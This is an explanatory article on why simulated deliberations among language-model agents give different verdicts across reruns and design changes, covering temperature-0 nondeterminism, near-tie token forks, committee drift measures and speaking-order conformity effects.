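# Run-to-run variance in deliberations simulated with language models

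## What a simulated deliberation is and why its result can change

A simulated deliberation is a discussion among language-model agents that ends in recorded opinions, a vote or a joint statement. A language model is a program that continues a text, and an agent is such a program plus instructions about whom to speak as. Researchers stage these discussions to see how citizens, experts or debaters might argue about a policy, and they treat the ending as the result, as they would with a real panel. The result may differ if they run the same discussion again or if they change something, such as the wording of the question or the order of the speakers.

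The method grew out of two lines of work from 2023. Lisa Argyle and colleagues, in *Out of One, Many*, gave a language model the demographic profiles of survey respondents and found that its answers could reproduce some of the overall pattern in the respondents' answers. Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a model debate questions with a checkable answer to make the answers more accurate. In a simulated deliberation, language models play people, as in Argyle's study, and debate one another, much as in Du's, usually on a question without a checkable answer.

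Much of the appeal of simulated deliberation is that real public deliberation takes time and money, which limits how often anyone can hold it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes simulation as promising a preview of its arguments, alliances and shifts of opinion. Some would go further and derive values from the simulation. If people judge better once they have heard the other side, a simulated discussion might show what they would value on reflection, on far more questions than any real assembly could take up.

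### One room, six personas, three rounds

Jang and colleagues, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, published their prompts, so their set-up is a convenient example. One of their questions is whether to solve environmental problems through stronger penalties and law enforcement or to start with voluntary efforts by citizens and firms.

A room is a group of six agents that deliberate together. Each agent must speak as a persona, a person described by age, sex, region, education, occupation, household and a short life story. Before the discussion starts, the experimenters privately ask each agent which of two positions it is closer to, and it has to choose one. They fill each room so that three agents start on each side.

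Then the first round begins, in a random speaking order. The first agent's prompt contains the issue, the two positions and a note that no one has spoken yet, and the agent writes two to four sentences. Those sentences go into a shared transcript. The second agent reads them before it writes its own, and so on to the sixth. After the round, each agent votes again in private, this time with the transcript in its prompt. The votes never enter the transcript, so the agents see one another's arguments but not one another's votes. Two more rounds follow in the same way.

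A run is one complete execution, from the first prompt to the last vote. Here it takes 42 calls to the model, for 18 speeches and 24 private votes. The verdict is the result that the experimenter records from the run, for example that four of the six agents end up favoring penalties. An experimenter who records only the majority will treat a 4–2 vote and a 6–0 vote as the same verdict, and so will find less variation in the same runs than one who records the share of agents on each side.

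This room has no mediator, meaning a model or agent that summarizes the others' views or drafts a statement for them. If it had one, the verdict might be an agreed text instead of a count, and deciding whether two runs reached the same verdict would then require judgment.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model processes everything in its prompt and gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a score, z. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

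pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, controls how randomly the model picks among candidates. In the paper's toy example, four candidates have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. The leading candidate's probability rises to 87 percent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45 percent at temperature 2.

The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the candidate whose range contains it. At temperature 1, the first candidate covers the range from 0 to 0.637 and the second covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 selects the second. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

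The seed is the number that fixes the sequence of draws, so the same seed, prompt and probabilities produce the same text. At temperature 0, the software makes no draws. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the software always picks the top-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding.

Jang and colleagues sample the speeches at temperature 1, with a limit of 400 tokens each, and take the votes at temperature 0. One run can therefore involve up to 7,200 random draws, and every speech after the first depends on the earlier draws. Fresh draws will almost certainly produce different speeches, but only rerunning the deliberation can show whether the vote changes too.

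### Why temperature 0 often fails to make a model repeat itself

Hosted models, which companies run on their own servers and rent out, often give different answers from run to run even when an experimenter fixes the seed or sets the temperature to 0. In theory, either setting should make the runs identical.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long chains of sums, and adding in a different order changes their last digits.

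Horace He attributes the difference in summation order between identical requests to batching. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the software chooses an order of summation that suits the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can alter the last digits of a researcher's scores even when the prompt is the same. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), whose timing can vary. Horace He thinks this explanation is mostly wrong, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same processor, gives exactly the same bits each time, and the calculations that produce a model's scores seldom depend on which thread finishes first.

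A change in the last digits matters when two tokens are nearly tied, but rarely when one is far ahead. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to the same question that diverge at such a near tie. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding chose the more probable token each time, so the two answers continued from different texts.

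In He's own test, a large open model, Qwen3-235B, gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight began to say "New York City". The rest of the 80 versions arose from differences at later tokens.

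How much such forks matter depends on the task and the model. Yuan and colleagues ran models under greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. For two models without such long reasoning, accuracy varied by less than 2 points. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed practically all the variation on that test.

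A fixed seed does not prevent this either. At temperatures above 0, each token has a range of numbers, and a random draw picks the token whose range it falls in. Rounding moves the boundaries between these ranges, so the same draw can pick a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) confirms across several GPUs and models that such small shifts in probability can noticeably change the text. Liu (2026) notes in *Faithful Delegates?* that seeded sampling in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, does not repeat exactly when vLLM batches requests.

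Engineers can fix the problem, but the model then runs more slowly. He rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of summation no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), routines of this kind give repeatable results on one type of GPU but not across types, and its own system, ReproFuse, fixes this by restricting the arithmetic further. Researchers who rent a model can't apply these fixes because the company controls how it is served. Hydari and Iqbal add that the company may also change the model version or how it routes requests. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still described temperature-0 output that depends on whether a prompt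 runs alone or in a batch.

In a deliberation, a changed word goes into the transcript, where every later speaker reads it. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, traced the effect of such changes in a committee of five agents that spends 20 rounds choosing among three ways to finance health care. They ran the model themselves under greedy decoding, checked that it replayed exactly, and then nudged its internal numbers at chosen tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the top two scores were close, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the gap was wide. They then continued the discussion to the end from 15 of the changed texts. All 15 transcripts stayed different, and three ended in a different decision. This shows that one changed word can be enough to change the decision, but three in 15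 is not an estimate of how often that happens in ordinary use, because the nudges were deliberate, some were far larger than any rounding error, and the researchers selected the 15 cases.

### Rerun variance and design sensitivity

Rerun variance is the variation between runs with identical design parameters. A design parameter is any choice the experimenter makes, such as wording, speaking order, personas, model or mediator. Design sensitivity is the variation in the verdict that comes from changing one design parameter. The seed is not a design parameter, because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

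Whether an effect counts as rerun variance or design sensitivity depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Jang and colleagues draw a new speaking order for each round, so any effect of the order is part of their rerun variance. An experimenter who fixed the order and then reversed it would count the same effect as design sensitivity.

Rerun variance and sensitivity to wording can each occur without the other. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, built a committee whose reruns were identical character for character. Rewording the case without changing any fact or option still often changed the committee's recommendation. When they used hosted models at temperature 0, the discussions diverged between runs even though nothing had changed. Better arithmetic would eliminate this divergence but not the sensitivity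 to wording.

With few runs, it is easy to mistake random variation for an effect of wording. Suppose a simulated deliberation favors penalties in 60 percent of its runs, whatever the wording. An experimenter who runs each of two wordings once will get different verdicts 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and may well conclude that the wording matters. Finding out whether it does requires repeated runs of each version.

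The main design parameters, with their settings in the Korean example, are these:

| Design parameter | Setting in the example | Should a change alter the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and equivalent wording | Two plain sentences, no letters or scales | No |
| Order of the options | Random for each persona, then fixed | No |
| Speaking order | Random in each round | Preferably not |
| Speaking format and memory | One at a time, with the full transcript | Possibly |
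| Who takes part | Three personas from each side | Yes |
| Information | The issue and two positions, no briefing | Yes |
| Model | GPT-6-sol, with five others for comparison | No, if the personas stand for real people |
| Mediator | None | Possibly |

Formatting and option order are irrelevant to whether penalties work better than voluntary efforts, so it is a defect if the verdict depends on them. But people deliberate so that the participants and the information they have can affect the outcome. If an experimenter replaces three retirees with three factory owners, or tells the group that an earlier voluntary scheme failed, a changed vote may be the right response.

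Korean citizens' opinions do not depend on which language model a researcher uses, so if the same personas reach different verdicts under two models, at least one model represents those citizens badly. The disagreement alone does not show which. Speaking order and mediation also affect real meetings, but ideally a recommendation would not depend on who happened to speak first.

### Variation without an answer key

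Suppose ten runs on the environmental question end in six majorities for penalties and four for voluntary efforts. If this were an arithmetic problem, one could check each run against the correct answer. Agreement among debaters is also some evidence of correctness on such problems, but Jang and colleagues point out that this reasoning does not carry over to deliberation, which has no answer key. The six-to-four count alone cannot show whether the arguments are finely balanced and a sensible panel could go either way, or whether the model has no settled tendency on the question and follows whichever argument comes up first.

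A verdict that stays the same in every run is also hard to interpret. If all ten runs produce a majority for penalties, the case for penalties could be strong, or all six agents could be expressing the model's default opinion. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes agents that settle on the same option whatever value perspective the experimenter assigns them. It treats this convergence as a failure because the purpose of a policy simulation is to find out what conclusions different perspectives lead to. An experimenter could eliminate run-to-run variance in such a system without learning anything more about the people it is supposed to represent.

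## Policy committees that reach different decisions from the same case

Developers often have several language-model agents discuss a decision, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. Shimao and colleagues tested whether discussion can instead enlarge a trivial difference enough to change the committee's decision. They posted the study in March 2026 as *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* and later changed the title to one that does not mention chaos.

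### Five agents and 20 rounds

The study uses 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income support, climate, online speech and AI governance. Nearly all offer three options. In the main health scenario, the committee chooses among a single public insurer, a public plan offered alongside private ones, and several strictly regulated insurers. The researchers wrote the options to be about equally attractive, so the decisions probably change more easily than they would if one option were clearly more attractive.

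In each of 20 rounds, every agent reads the most recent arguments, then writes its own and rates its preference for each option, for example 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. After the last round, each agent casts a private ballot, and a separate agent, the clerk, counts the votes and announces the majority decision.

In some committees, each agent has a role. The Welfare agent must weigh costs and benefits, the Rights agent must defend individual rights even where overriding them would benefit more people, the Equity agent must look out for disadvantaged groups, and the Security agent must watch for risks to institutions and public safety. The Chair has no particular concern to represent and must help the others work toward a reasoned consensus. In committees without roles, the agents receive none of these instructions. The researchers aimed for 20 runs per condition and usually got that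 many.

### How fast the runs drift apart

To compare runs, Shimao and colleagues average the five agents' preferences after each round. If one run's average is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and another's is (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) after the same round, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The largest possible distance is √2, or about 1.41, which occurs when one committee is wholly for A and the other wholly for B.

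The divergence D(t) is the average of this distance over all pairs of runs after round t:

D(t) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × Σ ‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖

Here R is the number of runs, pᵢ(t) is the committee's average preference in run i, and the sum includes each pair of runs once. Twenty runs give 190 pairs.

The index λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the natural logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. The distance therefore multiplies by e^λ each round, and by e^(17λ) from round 3 to round 20. The runs drift apart if λ is positive and come together if it is negative.

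The index measures only relative growth. A rise in D(t) from 0.01 to 0.05 gives the same λ as a rise from 0.1 to 0.5, though the larger distances are much more likely to come with different decisions. If half the runs favor A by round 3, the other half favor B, and no agent moves after that, λ is 0 even though the decision depends entirely on the run.

### Twenty wordings of the same case

For the first part of the study, the researchers ran the committee on their own machine, where reruns were identical, and used 20 versions of each scenario. One was the original, ten were AI-generated rephrasings, and nine differed only in formatting. The researchers checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints. They changed nothing else, so D(t) here measures design sensitivity, and any distance between two runs comes from the wording or layout of the case.

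The runs still diverged. λ was positive in nearly all 12 scenarios, with and without roles, and the final decision often changed between runs too. Decisions changed most readily in the scenarios on health financing, universal basic income, carbon pricing and the ranking of posts on social media.

In the health scenario, the runs diverged across the formatting-only versions as well as across the rephrasings. The formatting-only versions are a useful check because a change in layout gives an agent no legitimate reason to prefer another way of financing health care, whereas a rephrasing with a slightly stronger verb might.

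To measure how much of this came from discussion, the researchers had the agents in the same committees judge the case independently and vote without discussing it. The decision then usually, though not always, depended less on the wording than it did after 20 rounds of discussion, especially in the health, basic-income and carbon-pricing scenarios. Wording already affects the agents' first opinions, and discussion tends to add to that effect.

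This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exchanging arguments, though. A 20-round debate also involves far more text than a single vote, and two runs have more chances to diverge in a longer text. Runs of a single agent writing 20 rounds of argument without replies might diverge as well.

The result limits what an auditor can learn from an exact replay of such a committee. An auditor could reproduce every character of the transcript and still not know whether an extra line break in the briefing would have changed the recommendation.

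### Identical runs on hosted models

In the second part of the study, which used hosted models, Shimao and colleagues kept the prompts fixed, set the temperature to 0 and repeated each run, so D(t) measures rerun variance.

In the health scenario, the researchers combined two design choices. The five agents could run on one model or several, and they could have roles or not.

| Committee | λ | Growth of D over 17 rounds |
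|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | about 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | about 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | about 5 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | about 2.4 times |

Committees with roles drifted faster than those without when all the agents ran on one model, but more slowly when the models were mixed. So the results don't support a simple rule that more varied committees are less stable.

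These values are also less precise than four decimal places suggest. In one of the immigration scenarios, the researchers ran the committee with roles at eight temperatures. At temperatures of 0, 0.00001 and 0.0001, λ was 0.0838, 0.0879 and 0.0400. These settings are practically the same, because even at 0.0001 a token that scores only 0.001 below the top one has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being chosen. The three values are therefore almost repeat measurements of one quantity, each from 20 runs, yet they differ by up to a factor of about two. If the health estimates are about as noisy, the difference between 0.0541 and 0.0519 is within the noise, and even the difference between 0.0221 and 0.0541 could be partly luck. The value for mixed models without roles differs more clearly from the others.

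The other scenarios are another reason to be cautious about the effect of roles. At temperature 0, with one model in all five seats, λ was higher with roles in six of the 12 scenarios and lower in six. The average was higher with roles, 0.037 against 0.025, but more than half of the gap comes from the immigration scenario. At temperature 0.1, λ was higher with roles in eight scenarios and lower in four. All 48 estimates were positive, so some drift seems normal in these committees with or without roles.

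The effect of roles also appeared when Shimao and colleagues repeated that immigration scenario with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. At temperature 0, λ was higher with roles than without them for all four models and for the baseline, GPT-4.1-mini. Across the five models, λ with roles ranged from 0.0509 for GPT-4.1 to 0.1058 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these, and the figures may not carry over.

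Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made little difference. With roles, λ was 0.0838 at temperature 0 and 0.0822 at 0.7. Nine of the 20 runs at temperature 0 ended in a decision other than the most common one, compared with eight at 0.7. The random draws at the higher temperature must change the wording of the speeches much more than rounding errors do at temperature 0, yet they did not spread the decisions further. In this committee, a small disturbance seems about as likely as a large one to lead to a different discussion.

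The researchers also ran six wordings of the immigration case once each on a hosted model, and four ended in option A and two in option B. This is much weaker evidence about wording than the tests on their own machine. Nearly half of the identical runs departed from the most common decision, so run-to-run variance alone could explain a four-to-two split. One of the two wordings that led to B may also have differed in meaning, because it changed active statements such as "allocate grants" to passive ones such as "grants may be allocated", which can sound like permission instead of an instruction.

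λ across the six wordings was only 0.030, and the paper takes this as a sign that rewording disturbs the committee less than the servers' numerical noise does. That reading is hard to accept, because the six runs were subject to the same noise in addition to the changes in wording. Six runs give an imprecise estimate. It is also possible that different wordings put the runs further apart at the start, which would leave less room for growth and so lower λ.

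### The Chair and the memory of earlier arguments

To find which parts of the design make runs diverge, the researchers next deleted one role's instructions at a time but kept that agent on the committee.

In the immigration scenario, deleting the Chair's instructions had the largest effect. λ fell from 0.0838 to 0.0304, and all 20 runs ended in the same decision. In the full committee, the Chair changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, compared with 0.7 times for the Welfare agent and less than once in ten runs for the Rights agent. This is consistent with their instructions, which give the other four agents a position to defend but require the Chair to respond to what the others have just said. If the other four divide evenly, the Chair's latest preference decides the vote.

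Removing the Chair's instructions made the committee more stable but delayed agreement, with a majority typically forming by round 16 instead of round 2. Across five scenarios, removing these instructions tended to lower λ, but the evidence was strong only for immigration and health. In the health scenario, removing any other role either made little difference or increased the drift.

Shimao and colleagues also shortened the agents' memory. Normally the agents could see the last 15 arguments, which is three full rounds in a committee of five. When they could see only the last three, λ fell in all four scenarios tested (health, carbon pricing, social media and the release of AI models). The researchers also cut the memory to a single argument in the immigration and carbon-pricing scenarios, and λ was again lower than with the normal memory.

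This suggests how a small difference between runs grows. An unusual argument in one run stays in the agents' memory, other agents respond to it, and the next round builds on their responses. When the agents' memory is shorter, the argument drops out sooner and is less likely to affect the discussion.

But a shorter memory also limits deliberation. An agent that sees only three arguments can't respond to all four of its colleagues, and agents that saw no arguments would simply vote. The researchers acknowledge this and call for interventions that slow the drift without reducing the discussion to a one-step vote.

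### How a single word can redirect the committee

To find where two discussions first diverge, which the measurements of λ don't show, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai examined individual tokens in the health-financing debate. Their committee had no assigned roles and ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

They picked several positions among the first ten tokens of a speech, some where the two highest-scoring candidate tokens were nearly tied and others where the highest scored far above the second. While the model was generating the token at one of these positions, they added a disturbance to its internal state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the scores. The disturbance ranged from a thousandth of the state's size to its full size.

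The text changed only at near ties, where it changed in 11.8 percent of trials. Most of these changes followed very large disturbances. At near ties, the full-size disturbance changed the text in 334 of 640 trials (52 percent), and the next largest, three-tenths of full size, changed it in 128 of 640 (20 percent). The smaller disturbances together changed it in 142 of 3,200 trials (about 4 percent).

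A second test checked whether the near tie was the cause. The researchers calculated which change in the internal state would most directly reduce the leading token's advantage, then pushed the state in that direction or the opposite one. Reducing the advantage changed the text in 43.3 percent of trials, and increasing it did so in 2.5 percent. They did not find this surprising, since it follows from how the model picks tokens, but it confirmed that the explanation holds when the whole model runs.

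The text might also have changed less at positions with a clear leader because most of them were punctuation or fixed phrases, so the researchers repeated the test on words and numbers only. The text changed in 136 of 1,260 trials at near ties and in none of 1,260 at positions with a clear leader. The contrast also held in five other policy scenarios (14.9 percent against 0.2 percent) and in a model with 3 billion parameters (17.2 percent against zero).

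A changed word does not always change the decision. The researchers continued 15 altered discussions to the end. Preferences or the decision changed in four of them, and three of those four ended in a different decision. Sixteen control discussions, continued without disturbance, repeated exactly. A changed word might be filler that no other agent picks up, or it might alter a premise on which another agent builds its next argument. The size of the gap between two tokens affects whether the word changes, but the word's effect on the rest of the discussion depends on how the other agents use it.

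The disturbances were artificial, but real rounding differences in ordinary computation act at the same kind of position. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models in two common 16-bit number formats that round differently. With one small model, the two formats gave different answers to 59 of 100 mathematics problems. Where the answers diverged, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the scores were exactly equal. In the answers that stayed the same, the comparable gap was about 5.9.

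Two studies of speculative decoding, in which a model generates text faster by checking several guessed tokens at once, had similar results. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) traced all its altered texts to 47 distinct points, where the gap was never more than 0.023, compared with a median of 3.0 over all tokens. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), 39.2 percent of the divergences began at exact ties, which made up only 1.5 percent of all positions.

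Near ties are rare but hard to avoid in a long discussion. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, 1.1 percent of tokens had a gap of 0.023 or less. If five agents each gave a 100-token speech in each of 20 rounds, they would produce 10,000 tokens, and about 110 of those would be near ties at the same rate. Most would probably not affect the committee's decision, but a single one early on could change it.

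Whether different texts lead to different results depends a good deal on the task. When Du and colleagues had a model with 3 billion parameters write short programs, only 26.2 percent of the programs were identical in the two number formats, yet 97.6 percent had the same outcome when tested. On school mathematics problems, however, the same model's answer changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in 19 percent of cases. A finished policy argument doesn't have to pass a test, so there is less reason to expect two discussions that diverge to reach the same decision.

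The committee experiment has other limits besides the artificial disturbances. All the trials in the main test came from five speeches in one policy scenario, so they are much less informative than thousands of independent cases would be. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai also did not run a matching test on an agent writing alone, so they can't tell whether changing a word affects a committee more than it affects a single long answer.

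### Why growing differences need not be chaos

The index λ has the form of a Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which two almost identical states of a system move apart. In a deterministic system whose states stay within bounds, a positive exponent is a standard sign of chaos. In weather models, for example, a tiny error in today's measurements eventually ruins the forecast.

Shimao and colleagues treat λ as a practical index of instability and explicitly do not claim that their committees are chaotic in this mathematical sense. The theory concerns vanishingly small initial differences followed over unlimited time, whereas a rewording is a sizable change and the discussions last 20 rounds. The index also tracks only the committee's average preferences, not the rest of the transcript.

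A further difficulty with hosted models is that new numerical noise can enter with every call, so the runs may drift apart even if the discussion amplifies nothing. Suppose each run's average preference takes a random step of about the same size in every round, and existing differences neither grow nor shrink. The typical distance between runs then increases with the square root of the number of rounds. Between rounds 3 and 20 it grows by a factor of √(20/3), about 2.6. A straight line fitted to its logarithm has a slope of about 0.051, which is close to the λ of 0.0541 that the researchers found for the health committee with roles.

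The researchers checked that the growth was not due to chance. For the immigration committee, they shuffled the order of the rounds 2,000 times and recalculated λ each time. The real value was far above nearly all the shuffled ones, but a random walk would also pass this test, because the test detects only a trend over time. The researchers agree that repeated runs on hosted models are weaker evidence of amplification than runs on their own machine, where no new noise enters and all the later distance must come from the change in the case.

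Even on a fully controlled machine, answers do not separate as smoothly as the theory describes. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numerical form of a prompt and followed a small reasoning model as it wrote its answer. In about 90 percent of pairs, the two answers began identically, word for word, and the difference between the model's internal states could even shrink. Then one token differed, and the answers separated rapidly. An exponential curve usually fitted this pattern poorly. Jaca and colleagues still interpret the sensitivity as a sign of chaos, but say that the jumps from token to token prevent a reliable overall estimate of the exponent.

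A formal argument also rules out strict chaos, in which motion never repeats, under greedy decoding. A model that reads a limited number of recent tokens can be in only a finite number of states. Under greedy decoding each state always leads to the same next one, so the model must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this as a proposition. It matters little in practice for a policy committee, because there are so many possible states that a discussion can end long before it has to repeat.

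### When drift leaves the decision unchanged

A positive λ may not matter in practice if every run reaches the same decision, as happened in several cases in the immigration scenario. Without roles, at a temperature of 0.00001, λ was 0.0317, which means the distance grew by about 70 percent, but all 20 runs reached the same decision. With roles, at a temperature of 0.0001, λ was only slightly higher, at 0.0400, but eight of 20 runs departed from the most common decision. Deleting the Rights agent's instructions lowered λ from 0.0838 to 0.0711, but the number of runs that departed from the most common decision rose from nine to ten.

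λ describes how fast preferences in different runs separate, while the decision depends on which option the majority prefers. If the average preference for A is 0.8 in one run and 0.6 in another, both committees will probably choose A. Near an even split, a much smaller difference can change the result.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports an extreme example. A model received a blend of all its candidate words as its next input, instead of one chosen word. Its internal state moved chaotically, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step, but the most probable words repeated the same seven-token sequence throughout, so reading them would not have revealed the chaos.

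Agents can also argue at length without changing their positions. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) examined committees that debated opinion-survey questions. The tone of the debate strongly affected how much agreement the members expressed, but their final answers rarely differed from their initial ones. If policy committees behaved the same way, their transcripts could differ greatly from run to run while their votes stayed the same.

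An experimenter who needs only the majority decision should count how often that decision changes between runs, and can disregard a positive λ if it never does. But many people would use a simulated deliberation for more than that. If they report that 60 percent of simulated citizens support a policy, a drift in preferences can change that figure even when the majority decision stays the same. If they want a preview of the arguments that a real public might raise, two runs with the same vote can still produce different arguments, and λ won't reflect the difference because it is calculated only from the preference numbers.

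## Changing who speaks first

Most simulated deliberations use one of two speaking formats. In a round-robin format, agents speak in turn, and each reads the earlier speeches before writing its own. In a synchronous format, all agents answer at once and read one another's answers only afterward. A round-robin discussion needs a speaking order, but the experimenter often has no particular reason to give any one agent the first turn.

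Who speaks first could matter because the first speech becomes part of every later agent's prompt. If the second agent goes along with the first, the third sees two speakers in agreement and is under more pressure to agree too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that a cascade like this needs such a feedback loop, and that whether it corrects itself can depend on how much weight agents give to others relative to their own judgment. So speaking order may matter a great deal with some models and very little with others.

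### Blame in 1,000 everyday disputes

*Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tests both formats on disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a woman's partner accepts his daughter's thanks for a restaurant meal he paid for from the couple's joint account, and the woman asks whether she should have let it go. The researchers collected 3,272 posts from early 2025 and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most.

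The debaters were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all at temperature 1. They could decide that the poster was at fault, the poster was not at fault, everyone was at fault, nobody was at fault, or the post gave too little information. Their instructions told them to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and to change their minds if necessary, but not just to reach agreement. Each discussion ended when the agents agreed, and synchronous discussions lasted at most four rounds.

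In the synchronous format, Claude and GPT gave the same verdict in the first round on 66.1 percent of the dilemmas, before either had read anything from the other. Each agreed with Gemini on about 53 percent. When they disagreed, GPT rarely changed its first verdict, doing so on 3.1 percent of the dilemmas against Claude and 0.6 percent against Gemini. Against GPT, Claude changed its verdict on 28.2 percent and Gemini on 41.2 percent. Depending on the pair, 9 to 17 percent of the dilemmas ended in deadlock.

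GPT seemed the most stubborn of the three models in the synchronous debates but compliant in the round-robin debates, so a researcher who ran only one format would have judged it differently depending on which they chose. In the round-robin debates, Claude and GPT agreed in the first round on nearly 90 percent of the dilemmas when Claude spoke first, but on only about 40 percent when GPT did. Gemini also agreed with either of the others roughly 90 percent of the time when it spoke second.

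The 40 percent figure is surprisingly low, because Claude and GPT agreed on 66 percent of the dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer. Claude apparently agreed with GPT less often after reading its verdict. Claude may have used its turn to find fault with the previous speaker, or the round-robin instructions may have changed the models' verdicts before any exchange took place. Instructions can have a large effect. Gemini, for example, cleared the poster on about 27 percent of the dilemmas when it judged alone, but on more than 50 percent in the first round of a synchronous debate, before it had read anything from another agent.

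Sachdeva and van Nuenen also put all three models in one discussion and ran all six speaking orders. Nearly every discussion ended in agreement, and when Claude opened, almost 90 percent ended in the first round. When GPT opened and Claude spoke last, the group cleared the poster on more than 70 percent of the dilemmas. GPT leaned strongly toward that verdict when judging alone, clearing the poster on about 76 percent of the dilemmas, compared with about 52 percent for Claude. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second, so the first speaker's leaning prevailed only if the next speaker tended to go along with it.

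### Inertia and conformity

To separate a model's tendency to stick to its own verdict from its tendency to follow others, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a multinomial logistic model, a standard formula for predicting which of several categories someone will choose. For model m, dilemma d and round r, each possible verdict v gets a score:

score(v) = θₘᵥ + φ_dv + αₘ · [v was m's last verdict] + γ_prev,m · n_prev + γ_within,m · n_within

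The first term, θ, is the model's general tendency to give the verdict. GPT, for example, tends to clear the poster. The second, φ, is how strongly the dilemma itself favors that verdict, and it is the same for all models. The term with α, called inertia, applies only if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round. The last two terms measure conformity: n_prev counts how often the verdict came up in earlier rounds, and n_within counts how often it has already come up in the current round. In a synchronous debate n_within is always 0 because all the models answer at the same time.

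A difference of one point between two scores multiplies the odds between the two verdicts by e, about 2.72. The fitted values are easier to read as odds ratios, the factors by which each influence multiplies the odds of a verdict:

| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Following a verdict from earlier rounds | Following an earlier speaker in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
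| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT chooses between only two verdicts and, on its own, is three times as likely to choose "the poster is not at fault" as "nobody is at fault". It then has a 75 percent chance of choosing "the poster is not at fault". If Claude speaks first and chooses "nobody is at fault", GPT's odds change from 3:1 to 3:8.68, and that chance falls to 26 percent. If Claude starts with the same 3:1 odds and GPT speaks first and chooses "nobody is at fault", Claude's odds change only to 3:1.05, and its chance of choosing "the poster is not at fault" falls to 74 percent.

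Strong conformity also makes a larger group less useful. Suppose each of seven agents would clear a poster 70 percent of the time and blame the poster otherwise. If they vote without hearing one another, the majority clears the poster in 87 percent of runs. If they speak in turn, once each, with GPT's level of conformity, the majority clears the poster in only 74 percent, because the second speaker usually repeats the first and the rest follow. Two runs would then end in different verdicts 39 percent of the time instead of 22 percent. The example extends the formula to six earlier speakers, whereas the debates had at most two, but it shows how the random draws behind the first speech can decide the group's verdict.

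The inertia estimate probably overstates stubbornness. The formula has a term for each model and a term for each dilemma, but none for how a particular model judges a particular dilemma. If GPT would find a certain poster blameless every time, the fit counts that consistency as inertia. The conformity term is also flawed because it treats all earlier speakers alike, although GPT revised its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude than in other positions.

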